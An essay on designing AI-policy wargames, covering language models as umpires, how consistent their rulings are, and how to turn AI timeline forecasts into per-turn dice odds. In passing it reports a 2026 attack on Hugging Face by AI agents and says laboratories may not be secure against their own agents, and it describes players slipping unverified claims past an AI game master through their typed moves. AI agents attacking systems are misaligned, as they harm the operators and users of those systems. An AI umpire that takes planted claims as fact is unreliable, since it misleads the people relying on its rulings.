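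A language model can read a long proposal and rule on it in seconds. In-Q-Tel, which finds and funds technology for American intelligence agencies, has built a system called Snow Globe that does this. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how language models can play the characters, the umpire or both in Snow Globe. The umpire model receives every player's plan with the instruction, "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The designers found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player had ordered.

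This works well for a political crisis, but it is a poor way to judge Cedar's claim. The model is instructed to write a story that includes the plans, but not to assess whether a method works or how likely it is to work. It could easily write a convincing story in which Cedar's method succeeds and another in which it fails. Hogan and Brennen also report that the umpire model sometimes repeats itself from move to move or invents plans that players never made.

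Hogan and Brennen tested Snow Globe with a dispute between two fictional countries, running each combination of leaders 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders wanted peace above all, 4 times when one did, and 14 times when neither did. The pattern is plausible, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 1 and 4 about a third of the time. Language models played both leaders and the umpire, so the test can't show whether the umpire's rulings were good. Hogan and Brennen advise against trusting the raw probabilities. If a facilitator ran Cedar's claim 20 times and it succeeded in 12, the result would show how the model tends to rule rather than how likely the method is to work.

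The CIA has worked with In-Q-Tel on Snow Globe. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, list evaluating outcomes among its uses, but their April 2025 game did not test this. Six people worked through a geopolitical scenario with AI assistants. Those who answered a survey rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and all of them thought their assistant seemed accurate. The survey measured satisfaction, and nobody checked rulings against expert judgment. In earlier tests, a small model, Mistral 7B, often steered towards diplomacy even when its assigned character wouldn't have, and a larger model did so less. An umpire model with a similar tendency could make treaties succeed too often without the players having any way of knowing.

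George Mason University's game in November 2025 is also partly relevant, although the AI was a player, not the umpire. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that 15 military representatives from NATO countries faced a version of ChatGPT playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The AI produced coherent moves that divided the allies. But it also justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime safety treaty that doesn't provide for such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell there.

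A human gamemaster had checked the AI's moves for obvious errors, but these mistakes still reached the players. The Latvian attaché noticed the one about the treaty. In a game about AI, there might be no one present who could notice a similar mistake about training methods. Experts also complained that the AI explained what a move achieved but not why it had chosen that move over others. Wolfe recommends making the AI list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. An umpire model could similarly write out the best case for refusing Cedar before it gives any odds.

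### How consistent AI rulings are

Epstein's preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, measures how much AI rulings vary. Epstein runs the wargaming consultancy whose exercise the paper examines. The exercise is about the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents from OpenAI. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had AI models rule on them again with every die roll kept the same, so any change in the result had to come from the ruling.

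In one version, the AI started from the rulebook's odds and could adjust them. In the other, it set the odds on its own. Epstein then ran the same AI again and counted how many actions switched between success and failure.

| Who sets the odds | Results that changed with Claude Opus 5 | Results that changed with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The rulebook, with adjustments by the AI | 2.9% | 6.1% |
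| The AI alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Switching from one company's AI to the other's made about 3 percentage points more difference than rerunning the same AI, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. So an organiser should worry more about giving the AI a starting number than about which leading model to use.

This advice is hardest to apply to an unforeseen claim, because the rulebook has no number for it. In Epstein's exercise, the player estimated the starting odds. Using that rule for Cedar would probably make the rulings more consistent, but Cedar would set its own starting odds. The organisers could instead prepare starting odds based on the size of the claim, such as 40 per cent for a claim worth one turn of ordinary progress, 15 per cent for two turns and 3 per cent for four. The AI could then raise or lower the figure within a fixed limit and give a written reason.

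A panel of four AIs from different companies did not remove the problem. Its rulings changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. Total successes rose by only 8, so an organiser who checked the overall success rate would have seen little change.

Such changes matter most when a game depends on one action, as it would after Cedar's announcement. One of the exercise's published findings was that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This happened in 6 of the 9 games under the rulebook and in all 9 under the panel. The finding depended on 15 rulings across all the games, all about a single type of action. Each time Epstein ran one of the AIs again, the number of games in which it happened changed. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, stayed the same in all but one of the runs.

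The four AIs on the panel gave no useful warning of which rulings were unreliable. They could answer that they were not sure, but none did so in 1,511 rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 56 per cent. A facilitator who planned to step in only when an AI said it was unsure would never have stepped in. The panel's rulings were also no more likely to differ from the rulebook's result when its members disagreed widely about an action's odds.

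None of this measures accuracy, because the actions had no known correct results and Epstein has not yet carried out a planned comparison with human wargamers. An AI could give the same wrong ruling on Cedar's claim every time. The actions also concerned an incident investigation, so the error rate on technical claims about training could be higher or lower.

Players can also influence an AI umpire through what they write. In Contrary Research's game, each round covers about six months, and each team types one to three actions in ordinary language. The AI game master then updates four scores for every team. Cedar's player could write "we deploy our new training method, which independent tests have confirmed", and the AI might treat the tests as fact. The organisers could prevent this by giving the AI a separate list of facts established in play and telling it to treat everything else a player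 writes as a claim.

An AI seems more useful for preparing a ruling than for making one. While the teams negotiate, it could read Cedar's written answers, list the strongest objections and estimate how many months of ordinary progress the claim represents. The facilitator would still decide, but could spend the 45 seconds on the two or three objections that matter.

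## Checking a game's odds against forecasts and the record

The suggested starting odds for Cedar's claim are guesses, like most of the numbers in these games. A designer can compare these guesses with published forecasts and, once a game is a few years old, with what has happened since.

### A deliberately fast clock

The designers of Intelligence Rising developed its technology tree in 2019 and 2020, intending it to be a fairly accurate picture of the following decades. They then made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players take rapid change seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end of a game. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought, to their "chagrin", that the faster pace had been more accurate than their median estimates.

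This is the designers' impression of their own game, and they give no score to support it. The test was also short, because a game that started in 2020 with two-year turns would have completed only two turns by 2024. If a team put four units of talent on each project and had the 80 per cent chance of success used earlier, it would have completed two levels of the tree by then in 64 per cent of games, one level in 32 per cent and none in 4 per cent. Real progress equal to either one or two levels would have seemed to fit the game, so four years of history provide little evidence about whether the dice odds are right.

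In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says AI 2027 was meant to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The writers later judged that real progress was slower than in the scenario. The timeline exaggerated on purpose did better, by its designers' own account, than the one AI 2027's writers believed in. The two started about five years apart, so the comparison is loose, but a designer clearly can't assume that a date is accurate because someone sincerely believed it.

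### From a median date to a chance per turn

Forecasters often publish a median, the date by which they think an event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. A game needs a chance for each turn. If the median is $T$ turns away and the hazard rate $h$ is the same every turn, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $T$ turns is $(1-h)^T$, which must equal one half. Therefore

$$h = 1-0.5^{1/T}$$

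The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives median forecasts for when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In a game with six-month turns that starts in December 2026, those dates fall three and seven turns after the start.

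In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved both medians earlier and added one for Halstead.

| Forecast | Median date | Chance each turn | Chance within four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April | Mid-2030 | 9% | 33% |
| Lifland, August | January 2030 | 11% | 36% |
| Halstead, August | January 2029 | 15% | 49% |
| Kokotajlo, April | Mid-2028 | 21% | 60% |
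| Kokotajlo, August | November 2027 | 31% | 78% |

On a ten-sided die, Lifland's figures are roughly the chance of rolling a 10, and Kokotajlo's August figure is roughly the chance of rolling an 8 or higher. This conversion ignores the small chance, in the August forecasts, that an automated coder would arrive before December.

In August the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This assumption suits a game because the players decide whether to slow down. A designer who lowers the odds to allow for likely regulation and also lets the players regulate counts the same delay twice.

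### Why the chance shouldn't stay the same

A constant hazard rate always makes the first turn the most likely one for the event. Few forecasters believe that about a distant milestone. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, when its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. A constant rate starting that month would have made the next twelve months likelier than any later twelve-month period, whatever median the designer used.

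The August forecasts include the dates by which each forecaster puts the chance that the automated coder will have arrived at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. A designer can use these to work out the average hazard rate between those dates.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance per six-month turn, 10% to 50% | Chance per six-month turn, 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 30% | 28% |
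| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 14% | 4% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 11% | 2% |

Kokotajlo's forecast is very close to a constant rate, while the rates in the other two drop sharply after the median. Halstead also gives a 60 per cent chance that the coder will arrive by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, which implies a chance of about 14 per cent a turn until 2029, 11 per cent during 2029, 7 per cent in the early 2030s and 2 per cent from 2035. A constant rate with the same median would give 93 per cent by January 2035 and leave about one chance in 2,000 that the coder still hadn't arrived by January 2050, compared with Halstead's one in ten.

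The decline is partly because companies probably can't keep increasing their compute and staff this fast. The AI Futures Project expects both to grow more slowly in later years, which stretches out the late part of the forecast. A long wait is also evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, just as five failures were in the game with the secret roll.

A constant rate does little harm in a four-turn game, because the forecasts change most after the years the game covers. For a game that covers ten years or more, the designer should print a different chance for each period. This adds one row to the table, and the players needn't see it.

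### Medians that moved during the year

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. For a game starting in December 2026, those dates give odds of about 11, 21 and 31 per cent a turn. A designer who printed a table in January based on his forecast at the time would have set the odds at about a third of what his August median gives.

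Some of the change came from new data. METR had revised its measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024. The forecasters cut their estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to about 4. But Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what an automated coder requires. He had thought it would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year based on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

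By August the group preferred a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after an adjustment, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

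The group's full model combines this method with two others, based on METR's task lengths and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

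The forecasts changed again in November, after METR investigated Anthropic's research from inside the company and estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is harder to reach than the automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

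They reached the new forecast by several methods, which give a designer very different odds. The last column treats each date as a median.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Chance per six-month turn |
|---|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 88% |
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 45% or 37% |
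| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out, continued | Late 2027 | About 30% |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, continued | Mid-2028 | 21% |

Mowshowitz drew a more cautious conclusion from METR's report than some other readers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used different evidence when he moved his date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He relied partly on a new test in which AI's research taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That test has eight tasks and leaves out the choice of which problem to study, so it covers only part of what makes a good researcher.

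### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have often underestimated how much AI's abilities would improve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters did so, even though forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier.

A later panel is still far more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Half of 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, or about 1 per cent per six-month turn. The institute's AGI has to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so this figure could set the odds for the top of a technology tree but not for an automated coder. The institute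 thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Predictions can also be too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which could have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. That didn't happen, but the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than usual, without any very large jump. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's estimate was well above that, so his own appears to have been too low.

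AI 2027 made many checkable predictions and has received the most detailed grading. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each numerical prediction with what had happened and concluded that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66 per cent, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figures. By August their estimate was 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included.

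The scenario did well on some details. It gave China about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, which the AI Futures Project still considers reasonable, and a lag of about six months, close to the seven months the project now measures. But the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it had in the scenario. The scenario's American company was also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents. Both errors matter for the exercise based on AI 2027, because the strength of China's programme and the security of American laboratories largely determine what its players can do.

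The forecasters graded their own predictions, and between the February and August gradings they dropped some older predictions and changed how they measured others. Grades from an outsider using a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing. Still, few game designers have published anything that could be graded.

In November the comparison changed direction. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the fastest version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the forecasters take this one as a sign that something in the model is wrong.

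### How often progress jumps

Medians and hazard rates help estimate when a milestone might arrive, but not how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports a study of such jumps by the research group AI Impacts. For each technology, the researchers took a measure such as the range of a weapon or the speed of a message, extended the past trend, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new record represented. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 30 at once, the jump counted as 30 years of progress.

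They found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and an early transatlantic telegraph cable, that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

These counts show that large jumps happen, but a designer can't turn them into odds without knowing how many years of ordinary progress the researchers examined. The researchers were also looking for jumps, partly by following up suggestions, so they probably found more than they would have in a random choice of technologies. If, for illustration, the 63 events came from 40 measures with a hundred years of records each, there would be a jump in about 1.6 per cent of those 4,000 years, or 0.8 per cent of six-month turns. One of the ten largest jumps would occur about once in 800 turns.

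If a game tracks 20 separate abilities and each has a 1.6 per cent chance of jumping in a year, at least one will jump in 28 per cent of years. A designer should therefore decide whether a jump card applies to one ability, such as hacking, or to everything a team's AI can do. Jumps in a single ability can be fairly common, but jumps in everything at once should be rare unless the designer believes that AI's contribution to its own development makes the historical record a poor guide.

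Avin and colleagues told players of their early free-form games that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of being taken. A facilitator could apply the same rule to technology. If nothing the facilitator thought unlikely happens over ten turns, the game is probably too predictable, while five such events are probably too many.

### Trend, step or acceleration in 2026

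Whether AI capabilities jumped in 2026 depends heavily on the measure. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI in unfamiliar environments, rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September on the organisers' standard set-up. But Epoch AI's broad capability index stayed near its trend of about 15 points a year.

Both can be true, because a test score can leap while the ability behind it rises steadily if most of the questions are about equally hard. If AI improves by 15 points a year on the broad index, and nearly all of a test's questions become solvable within a seven-point range of that index, the score would go from almost nothing to almost full marks in less than six months without any change in the rate of progress. ARC-AGI-3 was also new in March, so the September score had no earlier trend to exceed, and nobody can say whether the rise was a capability jump as these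 games define it.

METR's report also makes the broad index harder to interpret. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the usual rate of progress before and after it. When METR included models Anthropic had kept internal, the results looked more like a lasting acceleration, to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

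These readings lead to different games, so a designer has to choose between them. The table shows points gained on the index, starting with an invented step of 7.5 points.

| Time since the start | Steady trend | One step, then the old trend | Twice the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 year | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 2 years | 30 | 37.5 | 60 |

After one turn, a step and an acceleration look identical. By the fourth turn, a team that prepared for the wrong one is off by 22.5 points, or a year and a half of progress at the old rate. A game could show players only the first turn's result and have them decide which of the two it was, as officials had to in late 2026.

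METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the analysis that matters most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 1.7 due to AI requires a progress multiplier of about 2.4. A designer who accepts METR's figure would therefore start a game at about 2.4, rather than the 1.5 suggested earlier for late 2026.

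Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the fast forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, in which the tasks AI completes are far shorter than METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either predicted.

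Naam's objection to timing progress by benchmark task lengths is strong, because the automated coder has to do real work. It is weaker against METR's report, which estimates how fast a company's models are improving. AI that handles only short tasks could still speed up a laboratory if its staff hand over thousands of them. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. That would be a good reason to give each laboratory in a game its own progress multiplier.

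### Testing a table

To test a table, a designer has to write down its odds, with a date, and define each event clearly enough for an outsider to judge whether it happened. "A leading company stops hiring human programmers by June 2027" can be scored, but "AI transforms research" is too vague.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade the stated odds. The designer subtracts the stated chance from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians give a 21 and 9 per cent chance that an automated coder arrives in the first turn. Those chances score 0.04 and 0.01 if none arrives, and 0.62 and 0.83 if one does.

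But the designer can learn very little from a single milestone. Four turns, or two years, without an automated coder would favour Lifland's odds over Kokotajlo's by only 1.7 to 1. A better test uses many smaller events from the same set of rules, such as an open model matching a given closed one within four months, a laboratory reporting a theft, or a chip delivery arriving late. If the table gives 20 such events a 30 per cent chance each, about six should happen. If those chances are right and the events are independent, twelve or more would happen only about once in 200 times. Events in AI often aren't independent, since one fast year can bring many forward together, so the designer should choose events from several turns and several parts of the game.

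Players can also help check the odds. When they record the rulings they disagree with, as players of the early free-form games did, the facilitator could also ask what odds they would have used. If most players in several groups independently say about 20 per cent for an entry the game sets at 60, the designer should at least look for the reason, though players who read the same newspapers and attend the same conferences can all make the same mistake.

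Designers can then replay the game under different forecasts. To keep luck out of the comparison, the facilitator rolls a number from 1 to 100 once and uses it for every version. The automated coder arrives in the first turn in which the forecast's cumulative percentage chance reaches that number. With a roll of 45, the coder arrives in the second turn under Kokotajlo's August forecast and in the third under his April one. It doesn't arrive within four turns under either of Lifland's forecasts.

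Different groups should play each version, because people who have seen the coder arrive will expect it. Each turn, the facilitator could ask every team how likely it thinks the coder is to arrive next turn and what it would give up for a treaty. If teams playing with 9 per cent odds answer the same way as teams playing with 31 per cent odds, the forecasts haven't affected how they play, and the organisers can spend their time on something other than the dates.
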